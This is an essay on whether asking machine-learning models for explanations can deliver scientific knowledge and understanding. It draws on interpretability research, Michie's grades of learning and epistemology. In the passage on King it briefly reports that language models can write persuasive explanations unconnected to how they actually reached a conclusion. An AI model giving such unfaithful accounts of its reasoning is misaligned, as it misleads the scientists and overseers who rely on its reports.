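# Can asking for explanations capture the goal of scientific understanding?

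## The claim and the terms it uses

Interpretability research tries to make the behaviour of trained machine-learning models understandable to people. A trained model is a program whose internal settings a computer has adjusted, over many examples, until its outputs fit the data. Scientists use such models to make predictions, which are often good even when no user can say how the model arrives at them. In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) explain why scientists want more than predictions. They write that a person who turns to a model for scientific understanding wants to gain knowledge, but nobody has a complete way of stating what knowledge is, so "the best we can do is ask for explanations we can convert into knowledge".

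### Goals that nobody can fully write down

The two sentences are one entry in a list that illustrates a general thesis about when people need explanations from machines. People often don't need them. Ad servers, postal-code sorters and aircraft collision-avoidance systems all work without human intervention, and Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that such systems may not need explanation, either because a bad result has no serious consequences or because study and real use have validated the system well enough for people to trust it.

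On their account, the need for explanation comes from *incompleteness* in how someone has formalised a problem. To train a model, an engineer has to write the goal as a quantity that the computer can raise or lower, such as the average error of the model's predictions. Testing the model also requires a quantity. Some goals can be only partly expressed this way, and neither training nor testing covers the part left out. An explanation gives a person the chance to look for problems in that part.

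Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be measured. When engineers combine several sensors to estimate a missile's position, they can calculate the likely error and account for it in later calculations. Small data sets and poor sensors also produce measurable unknowns. Incompleteness produces a bias whose size nobody has worked out, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's example is the effect of bringing expert knowledge into the choice of a model. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial from the same year, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) renamed the idea "underspecification" and added that more data or a cleverer algorithm would not help. That follows if the fault lies in the goal as written, since a better algorithm only gets closer to that goal.

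The 2017 review describes five scenarios in which goals are incomplete:

- Scientific understanding: a researcher wants knowledge, which nobody can completely define.
- Safety: nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail.
- Ethics: a lender may want a fair loan classifier, but fairness can be too abstract to encode in full, and some biases come to light only afterwards.
- Mismatched objectives: the system optimises a stand-in for the real aim, as when a clinical system controls cholesterol and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment.
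- Multi-objective trade-offs: two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accurate prediction, compete, and nobody knows exactly how much of one costs how much of the other.

Science differs a little from the other entries in Doshi-Velez and Kim's list. An engineer who asks why a car braked wants a safe car, and she uses the explanation to find where the car is unsafe. A scientist wants knowledge, and she is supposed to draw that knowledge from the explanation. The claim about science is also stronger than the general thesis it illustrates. Doshi-Velez and Kim call asking for explanations the best anyone can do only in the entry on science. When they sum up the list, they call explanations one of the ways to make gaps in a formalisation visible, which doesn't rule out a better way.

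Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had reached much the same general thesis a year earlier. He argued that people ask for interpretations when they care about something that they struggle to express as a formal objective. In his example from medical research, the investigators want to discover possible causes of a disease, but the training procedure only minimises error, which a model can do by picking up correlations. The training objective omits causation. Lipton establishes this gap between the scientist's aim and the training objective without any premise about the definition of knowledge, which is a first hint that the argument from incompleteness may not need one.

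### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument for explanations in science runs as follows.

1. A scientist who uses a model aims at knowledge.
2. Nobody can completely state what knowledge is.
3. So nobody can specify knowledge as a target for a model to optimise or for a test to measure.
4. People can ask for explanations, and can convert explanations into knowledge.
5. So asking for explanations of that kind is the best course available.

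Step 3 does not appear in the two sentences, but the inference needs it. It comes from the general thesis, which holds that incompleteness blocks both optimisation and evaluation. Step 2 fairly reports the state of philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, substantially revised January 2026), no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, and some philosophers doubt that there is one.

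In step 4, the argument replaces one undefined goal with another, a difficulty that Doshi-Velez and Kim come close to stating themselves. They call a system interpretable if it can explain itself to people or put things in terms they can follow, but concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Some of the researchers they cite treat an explanation as a kind of logical proof, others as an account of a mechanism. The change of goal may still be worthwhile, because a person can question an explanation or try it on a new case, and experimenters can measure what people manage to do with it, as Doshi-Velez and Kim propose.

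### An invented example

An example makes the terms in the argument easier to keep apart. Suppose an oceanographer trains a neural network to forecast the height of high tide in a harbour one day ahead. Its inputs are the past month's tide gauge readings, the phase of the moon, the air pressure and the wind. Its forecasts come within ten centimetres of the true height, which is accurate enough for the harbour pilots.

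For the pilots this is a *reliable model*, meaning that its predictions match what happens as closely as its users need. The same network might not be reliable for an engineer designing a flood barrier, who might need closer predictions. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, includes the software's history in his definition. For him, a reliable algorithm is one that people have specified, coded, used and maintained with the help of what he calls reliability indicators.

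The network is also an *opaque model*. The oceanographer can check its forecasts against the gauge but cannot follow how it produces them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) gives two reasons for this: a deep network contains so many functions and variables that no person or group can tell which were pivotal for a given output, and human minds are limited. *Grounds for trust* (2019), a paper on computational processes, starts from a definition on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything in it that bears on whether to believe the result. The tide network might therefore be less opaque to a specialist in neural networks than to the oceanographer. The type of model does not settle how opaque it is, since, as Lipton points out, a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact network.

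*Knowledge* is, roughly, true belief that is well founded and not true by luck. A pilot who reads the time of tomorrow's high water from the wrong year's table, and happens to get the right hour, has a true belief and a reason for it, but he does not know when high water is. Knowing that something is so also differs from knowing why it is so. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, starts with the step from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why it did. He describes a view, going back at least to Aristotle, that a person takes this step by coming to know the cause. The forecast can give the oceanographer knowledge that Thursday's tide will be high, but it contains nothing about why.

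An *explanation* is an answer to the question why or how something is so. In the harbour example, we can ask why Thursday's high water will be higher than last week's. The answer is that the moon is new, and at new moon the sun and the moon pull along the same line. We can also ask why the network forecast a high figure for Thursday. That answer has to mention the network's inputs and what it does with them, so it is about a piece of software. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) warns that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and calls the terminology misleading. A scientist who asks for explanations to learn about the sea has to get from how the model works to how the sea works.

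A *faithful explanation* correctly reports what a model computes or relies on. Suppose explanatory software reports that the network relied on the phase of the moon, when the network actually ignores that input and gets the rhythm of the tides from the gauge reading of about a fortnight earlier. The report is false of the network, even though it describes the real tides fairly well. A faithful report would mention the fortnight-old reading and leave out the moon, but a reader who knows no astronomy would learn little from it about what moves the water. Explanations can be unfaithful for ordinary technical reasons. One family of methods, which Kim and Doshi-Velez call mimic models, trains a second, simpler model to imitate the first and takes the explanation from the second model, which may compute similar outputs in a different way.

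How much unfaithfulness matters is disputed. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, holds that in a scientific explanation both the thing explained and the statement that explains it must be true, since otherwise Ptolemy's astronomy and the phlogiston theory would have provided genuine explanations. He thinks nobody can meet this standard for most decisions of an opaque model. He concludes that people should aim to understand such models, and may use aids that are not entirely faithful to them, much as physicists use idealisations that are literally false.

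*Understanding*, finally, is a person's grasp of why or how something is so, or of how the parts of a subject fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts it with simple knowledge. I can know that it is raining just by looking, while knowing almost nothing about rain. Understanding usually takes more work, and its objects are more interconnected. The entry gives an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Someone who hears from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides seems to know why the tides rise and fall, but Pritchard expects her to keep asking questions until she sees how the cause produces the effect. She might wonder why most harbours have two high tides a day when the moon passes overhead only once.

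### From "understanding" to "knowledge"

Doshi-Velez and Kim title their entry on science "Scientific Understanding" but write only of knowledge in it. In the tutorial, the scientist's aim is again to understand something new. They evidently use the two words interchangeably, as people do in ordinary talk, but the difference matters for the argument. If the goal is to know that the tide will be high, the oceanographer has already achieved it, provided the network is reliable and she has grounds for thinking so. If the goal is to know why the tide will be high, she needs an explanation. If the goal is understanding in Pritchard's demanding sense, she may not achieve it even with an explanation that she knows to be correct.

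The verb "convert" is similarly ambiguous. Suppose the oceanographer receives a faithful report that the network relies on the reading from two weeks earlier. She may believe it because she trusts the method that produced it, in which case she learns a fact about her network. She may recognise two weeks as half a lunar month and connect the report with what she already knows about the sun and moon, in which case most of the conversion depends on her earlier training in astronomy. Or she may treat the report as a hypothesis about the sea and check it against gauges in other harbours. Lipton describes something close to this last procedure when he writes of interpreting models to generate hypotheses that scientists can then test by experiment. But in that procedure the test justifies the resulting belief, and the explanation only suggests what to test.

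Doshi-Velez and Kim do not describe the conversion. Their other remarks about science are about the kind of explanation a scientist is likely to need. They expect scientists to want general patterns, such as which features govern galaxy formation, more than the reasons for a single output, and they note that a scientist may have hours or days to study an explanation.

### Four views of the argument

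Doshi-Velez and Kim hold the practical view that when people cannot specify what they want, they should ask for explanations and judge the results. Holding this view means accepting all five steps. Lipton shares the reasoning behind step 3 but not the premise about knowledge.

Some philosophers hold that to understand why something is so is to know a correct explanation of it. Kareem Khalifa is the best-known defender of this reduction. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argued for the broader thesis that understanding is a kind of knowledge, which he described as contrary to the prevailing view among epistemologists. On Khalifa's view, the argument can safely move from "understanding" to "knowledge". Steps 1 and 4 hold, and conversion consists in coming to know that the explanation is correct. Steps 2 and 3 are harder for him to accept because his account, as the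 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, needs a plausible theory of knowledge. He can grant that no complete definition exists, but not that philosophers have nothing useful to offer in its place.

Others, including Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Alison Hills, think that understanding requires abilities a person can lack even when they know the explanation, such as drawing new inferences or handling an unfamiliar case. They would object that step 1 names too modest a goal and that step 4 stops too early. An oceanographer who knows the explanation of the tides on good authority might not know what would happen to them if the moon were farther away. Step 3 also looks weaker on this view. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adopts the criterion that people can understand a phenomenon if an intelligible theory of it exists, because this makes it possible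 to judge by scientific outcomes whether researchers have understood a new idea. If the paper is right, a goal can be testable without a complete definition.

The remaining view is that science can have knowledge without explanations. Durán calls his version computational reliabilism. Its central claim is that an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, whether or not anyone can see how the algorithm works. This view does not dispute step 1 but rejects step 5, since establishing that a model is reliable would be another route to knowledge, and perhaps a shorter one. Doshi-Velez and Kim already allow something similar for collision avoidance, where they accept validation in place of explanation. Durán applies the idea to algorithms across the sciences. The network's reliability would then let the oceanographer know how high the water will be on Thursday, but she would have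 to look elsewhere to learn why.

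## The practical case for asking for explanations

The oceanographer can learn very little about the sea from the tide network's average error. Two networks might both be wrong by ten centimetres on average, even if one copies the rhythm of the gauge's readings and the other combines the moon's phase with the air pressure. She can tell them apart by asking how each one arrives at its forecasts.

Doshi-Velez and Kim take this use of explanations from the psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues, who noted that explanations can reveal an incompleteness. If a system gives a workable explanation of its output that does not match real-world causes, the user can notice a problem that a test of accuracy could easily miss. The oceanographer needs only some oceanography, not a definition of knowledge, to see that a network that ignores the moon has left something out.

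Doshi-Velez and Kim do not claim that explanations are better than a good definition. Where researchers have formalised what they want, as with some notions of fairness and privacy, they have done plenty of rigorous work without needing interpretability.

The rest of the case is that people can test whether an explanation is good. In 2017 many researchers weren't doing so. They declared a class of models interpretable, such as short decision trees, and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the underlying standard as "you'll know it when you see it". They think it is a reasonable place to start, but it isn't enough to determine whether a model that uses only a few inputs is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

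Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give a stronger reason to distrust first impressions. A vivid picture can make people feel they understand, whether or not it is faithful. They discuss saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. When other researchers reset all of a network's internal settings, many of the methods they examined still produced nearly identical maps. The maps tended to highlight edges, which people find striking anyway.

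### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three kinds of test, which differ in how closely they resemble the task the explanation is meant to help with.

In an *application-grounded* evaluation, people do the real task with the help of the explanation. The scientific example in the 2017 review is a visual tool for correcting a program's segmentation of microscope images into separate structures. Experimenters would have users correct the images that the scientists need and measure how well they do. In other applications, they might count the errors or new facts that users find. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by people, since a machine's explanation may be better than none but worse than a colleague's. Such studies take a lot of expert time, but a shorter version of the task can attract more volunteers.

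A *human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or work out how the input would have to change for the output to be different. An experimenter could show volunteers an explanation of the tide network and a new day's readings, then ask what height the network will forecast. The right answer is the network's forecast, even if that forecast is wrong. A volunteer could therefore get a perfect score by learning how the network behaves, without learning anything true about tides. A test like this can show that an explanation is intelligible, but not that it is useful to a scientist.

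A *functionally-grounded* evaluation measures a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, without involving people. Someone comparing two tide models might count each model's inputs and prefer the model with fewer. That count is informative only if earlier experiments have shown that people follow models with fewer inputs more easily. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level of evaluation mainly for stand-ins that have passed such a check. They also allow it for early-stage methods and when experiments on people would be unethical.

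A newer approach is to use a language model as a stand-in for the human reader. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses language models to judge how interpretable other models are, but acknowledges that it is unclear how far the results apply to people. This caution seems justified. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) found that explanations that language-model judges rated highly gave learners no advantage over studying alone.

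Doshi-Velez and Kim want each level to correct the others. They imagine a large table with a row for every real task and a column for every method of explanation. Each cell would record how well people did at that task with that method. Researchers could then analyze the table statistically to find which properties of tasks and explanations matter. The table would be expensive to build, because every cell requires a study in a real application. But it would let researchers work out what makes an explanation good by looking at which explanations had helped people, and with which tasks.

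### Explanations fit for scientists

Doshi-Velez and Kim also guess at what the table would show for science. They think that scientists need general patterns, time to study them, and explanations in a form that suits what they already know. They call the units in which a person takes in information *cognitive chunks*. An oceanographer has a chunk for "spring tide", the especially large tide that comes around each new and full moon. She can follow an explanation that uses those two words, while a beginner would need a column of dates and heights to see the same pattern.

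The chunks in an explanation may be raw inputs, combinations of inputs that mean something to the expert, or typical examples. Explanations also vary in how many chunks they contain and whether they build new chunks out of old ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest varying these properties one at a time in cheap human-grounded experiments. They suspect that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. If so, the number of inputs is a poor measure of how intelligible scientists find a model. The preference is also a little worrying when experts hope to learn something new, because they will most easily accept an explanation that agrees with everything they believe.

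### Michie's three grades

All these tests measure whether an explanation is useful, but they don't yet establish what converting one into knowledge would involve. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) describes this step as a kind of installation, in which a person has understood an explanation once it has been successfully installed in them. It describes knowledge as the shared collection to which people add explanations as they find them. We would still need a way to check that an installation had worked.

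Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, had proposed such a check in 1988. As *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) recounts, the field had concentrated on predictive accuracy, which is easy to measure, and neglected comprehensibility, which is not. Michie distinguished three grades of machine learning, and King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, restates them along these lines:

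- A *weak* learner gets better at prediction as it learns from data.
- A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in an explicit symbolic form, such as a set of rules.
- An *ultra-strong* learner also communicates what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than they could have by studying the data alone.

The tide network is a weak learner. A program that used the same records to print "the highest water comes near a new or full moon" would be a strong learner. Whether it was also ultra-strong would depend on how that sentence affected the people who read it.

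In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues defined a measure that made it possible to test for Michie's third grade. The *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reproduces their definition, in which a program's comprehensibility for a given population is the mean accuracy with which people in that population can classify new material after studying the program briefly and without seeing it again. Using new material stops people from succeeding by remembering the examples, and taking the program away stops them from looking up the answer.

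Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, added a comparison with people who learn without the machine. The 2025 paper by Ai and colleagues states the resulting measure in full. Experimenters draw two separate groups at random from the same population. One group briefly studies a set of examples, the other briefly studies what the machine has produced from those examples, and both answer questions about new cases. Then:

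*explanatory effect = mean score of the group taught by the machine − mean score of the group that studied the examples alone*

The subtraction removes what people could have worked out for themselves. In the 2025 version, the machine's output can take any form, including pictures and ordinary prose, and scoring can be graded as well as right-or-wrong.

### The measure with invented numbers

Suppose ninety students who have never studied tides must predict which of three days will have the highest water in a harbour. Thirty of them, chosen at random, study a table of past days listing the moon's phase, air pressure and water height. Another thirty study a rule that a program extracted from the table: choose the day closest to a new or full moon or, if two are equally close, the one with the lower pressure. Everyone then puts their papers away and answers twenty new questions. The students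 with the table average 12 correct answers, a score of 0.60, and those with the rule average 16, a score of 0.80. The explanatory effect is 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20.

The last thirty students get a longer set of rules from the same table, with twenty-five clauses that include exceptions for the wind and the season. A computer following these rules makes fewer mistakes than one following the short rule, but the students can't remember them all. They average 9 correct answers, a score of 0.45, so the explanatory effect is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15, which means they would have done better with the table.

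Ai and colleagues require a positive effect for the ultra-strong grade. They also require a statistical test, because two groups will differ a little by chance. If scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of the difference between the means of two groups of thirty is the square root of (0.20²/30 + 0.20²/30), or about 0.05. The gain of 0.20 is nearly four times that and the loss of 0.15 nearly three times, so chance is unlikely to explain either, though it could easily explain a gain of 0.05.

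The negative result is more instructive. In the 2020 paper, Ai and colleagues call such explanations *harmful* and propose that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window", where it is short enough to take in and easy enough to carry out. The twenty-five clauses in the example fall outside the window even though they are accurate and describe exactly what the program does. The size of the effect also depends on who is learning, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim's remarks on expertise would suggest. Professional oceanographers might do well with the long rules and gain nothing from the short one because they already knew it.

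This experiment did not require a definition of knowledge. If conversion means that an explanation enables a person to get new cases right that they would otherwise have got wrong, then experimenters can check step 4 of the argument.

### From explaining to teaching

King, who led the work on the early robot scientists Adam and Eve, makes Michie's third grade a central objective for machines that do research. He calls teaching an "operational bridge" between machine discovery and human scientific understanding. He thinks the strongest test would be whether scientists taught by the machine can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. His criteria for judging whether a machine has made a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize include "explanation", and the evidence he asks for there is a controlled study of human performance.

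King also requires an explanation to be faithful to the evidence and reasoning behind the result, which the explanatory effect doesn't measure. He adds this requirement because language models can write persuasive explanations that have little to do with how they reached a conclusion. He expects one discovery to need several explanations, since what suits a mathematician may not suit an experimental biologist. The machine should take account of what the person it is explaining to already knows.

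Kim's work has moved in the same direction. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. They suggest that the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised experts, reflected a general pattern for which human players had no concept. Using a familiar word for such a pattern can mislead. For example, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a unit in a network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, which encourages people to assume that the network's category is the same as ours. Hewitt and colleagues would rather coin a new word and learn its meaning by using it. They grant that a long enough description in existing words might work, but people can't easily combine long descriptions into further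 thoughts. This develops an idea from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who mentioned explanations that define a new chunk and then use it.

To illustrate this, Hewitt and colleagues added invented words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. They trained only the string of numbers that represents each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. Two of the words conveyed human ideas to the model, one about the length of an answer and one about variety among answers. The third was meant to convey a concept from the model to people, as a word for scientists would have to, and stood for whatever Gemma itself rates as a good answer. When the researchers asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma's replies were effusive, and it rated them 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for its replies to the opposite request. This is modest evidence that the word captured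 something about the model's preferences. The experiment did not measure whether people who learned the word could predict Gemma's ratings, which Michie's criterion would require them to do.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the single explanation with a conversation. The model keeps track of what the user knows and where they are confused, offers explanations unprompted, and over many turns helps the user understand how it thinks. The aim is to find the user's zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the tasks a learner can do with guidance but not yet alone. One imagined application extends an earlier study in which grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero. In a conversational version, the model would notice, for example, that a player understands sacrifices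 but struggles with positional play, then set suitable puzzles and answer questions.

Older interpretability research mostly treated explanations as a means to something else, such as finding faults, whereas Kim and colleagues value people's understanding of the machine for its own sake. They say that nobody can evaluate that understanding directly, so they fall back on the practical strategy of 2017. If the machine's concept can be checked, testers can see whether the person applies it correctly to new cases. If it can't, they can look for improvement at a task, such as a rise in a chess player's rating.

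Conversation makes the explanatory effect harder to interpret, however. The learner's replies affect what the model says next, so no two people receive the same explanation. An experimenter could still randomly assign people to either the tutor or the examples and take the difference between the two groups' averages. That would measure how well the tutor teaches, but it wouldn't show which of the things the tutor said helped. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that controlled comparison and replication become exceptionally difficult. They add that the method relies on a cooperative model, and that models often don't know why they behave as they do. When a model doesn't know, Kim and colleagues hope that it and the person can find out together.

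### Skill without knowledge

A critic could accept that teaching raises people's scores and still deny that it gives them knowledge. Ai and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can inspect and pass on, from implicit knowledge, which comes with practice and which they cannot put into words. A pilot with thirty years in the harbour may sense when the water will be high without being able to say how he knows. If the students with the short rule have gained only implicit knowledge, they cannot explain to another scientist what they learned, even though their scores have gone up.

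The design of the experiments makes it unlikely that learners picked up only a knack, because a knack takes practice and these learners see an explicit statement only briefly. Experimenters can also ask people to give their reasons, and Ai and colleagues analysed what their participants said as well as how they scored. Another way to check is to change the task. In the 2025 trial, people learned a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits and then had to find a blockage in a system of pipes and a number in an ordered list. A habit tied to the look of a circuit diagram would help little with the pipes.

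The critic has a better point about truth. According to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018), a practical explanation must enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, but it need only be approximately true. Knowledge, by contrast, requires truth. Suppose we told the thirty students that a sea god stirs at every new and full moon, and more strongly when the air pressure is low. They would choose the same days as the students with the short rule and score 0.80, so the story would have an explanatory effect of +0.20.

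Defenders of the practical case can reply that every examiner has this problem. A physics teacher has no complete definition of knowledge either, but when she suspects her class has learned the answers by rote, she sets a harder question. King's test is harder in this way. Someone who believes in the sea god cannot work out what the tides would do if the moon were farther away, or design an experiment to find out. Questions like these would separate the two groups, although both scored 0.80 on the original test.

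Harder questions won't expose every falsehood, because a false theory can support good predictions over a wide range of cases. Ptolemy's astronomy did so for centuries, and a student who learned it would have predicted the planets' positions better than before. Testing learners can show that they have understood an explanation and can use it, but establishing whether the explanation is true takes observation and experiment. Doshi-Velez and Kim can accept this without giving up their claim, since a scientist who asks for an explanation can still check it.

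## The view that understanding is knowledge of explanations

A student who believes that a sea god stirs at every new moon can predict the day of the highest tide, but few people would say that she understands the tides. According to a simple and long-standing account in the philosophy of science, she lacks a correct explanation. The philosopher Peter Lipton wrote that understanding is "not some sort of super-knowledge" but only more knowledge, specifically of causes. If he was right, Doshi-Velez and Kim lose nothing by treating understanding and knowledge as the same goal.

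### Grasping a correct explanation

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) defends what he calls the simple view, on which a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it.

Most harbours have two high tides a day. According to the textbook explanation, the moon pulls hardest on the water nearest to it, less hard on the body of the earth, and least on the water on the far side. These differences stretch the ocean into two bulges, one facing the moon and one facing away, and the turning earth carries a harbour through both in just under 25 hours. To grasp this explanation in Strevens's sense, someone has to grasp that each of these things is so. They also have to grasp how the parts fit together, with the uneven pull producing the bulges and the bulges producing the high tides.

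Strevens argues that the explanation has to be correct, because otherwise people who believe a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year would understand how it formed. He allows that they may have a narrower, purely psychological kind of understanding, but thinks we almost never mean this when we say someone understands. A simplified explanation can still be correct. The two bulges belong to an imaginary earth without continents, and on his account leaving out the continents is acceptable if they make no difference to the fact being explained.

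Strevens thinks someone can know an explanation without grasping it. A person may know Newton's laws, and know from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, without seeing how. Strevens thinks this person does not understand Kepler's laws. Similarly, a person could know on good authority that the moon raises two tidal bulges but not see why there should be one on the far side. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) analyses grasping as an ability to recognise instances of the properties that an explanation mentions. He therefore supports only half of what the 2017 argument needs. He thinks scientists cannot understand without an explanation, but he does not think that knowing one is enough.

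### From grasping to knowing

Grimm agrees that accepting an explanation is not enough for understanding. In his example, a mechanic tells him that his car's gauges are dead because of a bad ignition switch. Grimm has good reason to believe this, but no idea how a switch could have that effect. He could accept any number of further statements on the mechanic's word and still not see the connection.

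Grimm concludes that understanding is a kind of knowledge that involves a richer sort of belief. A person can believe that 2 + 2 = 4 because a teacher said so or because she sees that it must be so. She knows it either way, but her belief is richer in the second case. On this view, someone who understands why the tides rise twice a day has a true belief about the cause, which is not true by luck, and she sees how the tides depend on that cause. For Grimm, seeing this involves being able to say what would happen if things were different. For example, the moon would raise no bulges if it pulled equally hard on every part of the earth. In his later work, Grimm adds that she primarily grasps the causal relationship itself rather than a proposition about it.

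Paulina Sliwa defended a more direct reduction in 2015, on which knowing is both necessary and sufficient for understanding, so anyone who knows why the tides rise twice a day understands why they do. One difficulty is that a schoolchild and an oceanographer may both know why, although the oceanographer understands it better. A defender could reply that knowing why also comes in degrees, and Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, lists philosophers who have argued that it does.

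*Understanding Phenomena* (Kelp 2015) defines understanding as a matter of degree. Someone understands a phenomenon maximally if her knowledge of it is fully comprehensive and maximally well connected, and lesser degrees of understanding approximate this. We can truly say that she understands it, without specifying a degree, if she knows enough to perform a task determined by the context. A pilot may know enough about the tides to explain to passengers why the ferry leaves later each day, but not enough to help design a flood barrier. This definition suits Doshi-Velez and Kim's practical approach, because experimenters can set the task. However, success at the task would not prove that the person had knowledge, as the example of the believers in the sea god showed.

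Kelp also denies that all the knowledge relevant to understanding must be knowledge of explanations. He relies on Peter Lipton's discussion of a thought experiment by Galileo. If heavier bodies fell faster, a light body tied to a heavy one should slow it down, yet the pair should fall faster because it is heavier than either body alone. This contradiction shows that the rate of fall cannot depend on weight. Kelp thinks that someone who follows the argument understands why it can't, even though proving the alternative impossible explains nothing. Strevens replies that the argument provides understanding only if the physical intuitions behind it are part of the correct explanation. If Kelp is right, a scientist could improve her understanding of the tides by learning facts that explain nothing, such as the exact interval between high tides, and a reliable model could supply those facts without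 any explanation.

### Better and worse understanding

Khalifa gives the most detailed account of degrees in his 2017 book. Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, calls all the correct explanations of a fact, together with the relations between them, its *explanatory nexus*. He then compares two people's understanding of why something is so. One understands it better than the other if and only if, other things being equal, she meets at least one of two conditions:

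- She grasps the explanatory nexus more completely.
- Her grasp of the nexus is more like scientific knowledge.

A person understands a phenomenon more completely if they know more explanations of it, more important ones, or more detailed ones. A beginner may know only about the moon's effect on the tides. A better-informed student knows that the sun also raises two bulges in the ocean, less than half as large, and that both effects occur because gravity weakens with distance. An oceanographer can also explain why one of the day's two high tides is often higher than the other.

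The second condition depends on how the person came to hold the explanation. By Khalifa's definition, which De Regt and Höhl quote in their review of the book, someone has scientific knowledge that one thing explains another if her belief that it does is *safe* because of her scientific evaluation of explanations. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. To evaluate explanations, she considers the plausible candidates, works out what evidence each would lead her to expect, and eliminates those that do not fit the evidence she has.

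Khalifa applies both conditions to an episode in particle physics. James Bjorken had found scaling laws that explained how particles scattered, but nobody knew the mechanism behind them, and there was too little experimental evidence for the explanation. One physicist complained that nobody seemed to understand what the scaling meant. Richard Feynman supplied the mechanism with a model of smaller constituents, which physicists later identified with quarks. His model made their grasp more complete. Their grasp also became more like scientific knowledge when they compared the model with its rivals and found that it did better.

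The lowest degree of understanding on Khalifa's scale is *minimal understanding*, which requires only that a person believe an approximately correct explanation, even if she has not evaluated it. De Regt and Höhl object that this is a very weak kind of understanding, and that comparing it with such a demanding notion of knowledge easily makes understanding look less valuable than knowledge.

### The objection from luck

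Knowledge excludes being right by luck, so if understanding does not, it cannot be a kind of knowledge. Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that a lucky person can understand, and Grimm discusses his example at length. A reader learns from a textbook why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America. Everything she reads is true, but most other books on the subject are full of errors, and if she had picked up one of those, almost everything she believed about it would be false. Kvanvig concludes that her beliefs are too lucky to be knowledge. He thinks she still understands, because understanding requires only that she have the facts right and see how they explain one another.

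Duncan Pritchard uses a case about a fire to argue for a narrower claim. Khalifa (2013) restates the case in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*. Nero comes home to find his house in flames and asks a firefighter what caused the fire. She correctly tells him it was a faulty breaker box. Nero does not know that most of the people nearby in firefighters' uniforms are on their way to a costume party. He could easily have asked one of them instead and received a false answer.

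Pritchard compares Nero with a driver who sees a real barn in a county full of barn façades. Most epistemologists deny that the driver knows she has seen a barn, because she could easily have been looking at a façade. If Nero is like her in every way that matters, he does not know why his house burned down. But Pritchard thinks Nero does understand why, because he has all the true beliefs he needs and got them by asking a real expert. Pritchard would not say so if something had come between Nero's belief and the facts, for example if the firefighter had been guessing.

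### Replies to the objection

Grimm first argues that luck can prevent understanding. Suppose someone slips a drug into Albert's coffee, and he hallucinates his dog bumping a table and knocking over a vase. By coincidence, this is really happening in front of him. His belief about the cause is true and he grasps how the cause produced the effect, but we would hardly say he understands why the vase fell.

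Grimm then points out that Kvanvig's example is ambiguous. The book might be unreliable and correct by accident, or it might be reliable but surrounded by unreliable ones. He thinks that an unreliable book can give a reader neither knowledge nor understanding. If its author guessed the explanation from a single case, he does not understand why the Comanches were dominant, and it is hard to see how a reader could get that understanding from his book.

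He borrows an example from John Hawthorne for the case of a reliable book among bad ones. Six children each pick a book at random to look up the capital of Austria, and only one book has the right answer. When asked which child knows the capital, people tend to choose the one who read "Vienna", even though that child was lucky. So people may credit Kvanvig's reader with knowledge as well as understanding. If she has already believed twenty books of lies on other subjects, we become reluctant to credit her with either.

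| The book | Other books within reach | Kvanvig, as Grimm reads him | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Mostly reliable | Knowledge and understanding | Knowledge and understanding |
| Reliable | Mostly unreliable | Understanding only | Both or neither, depending on the details |
| Unreliable | Mostly reliable | Understanding only | Neither |
| Unreliable | Mostly unreliable | Understanding only | Neither |

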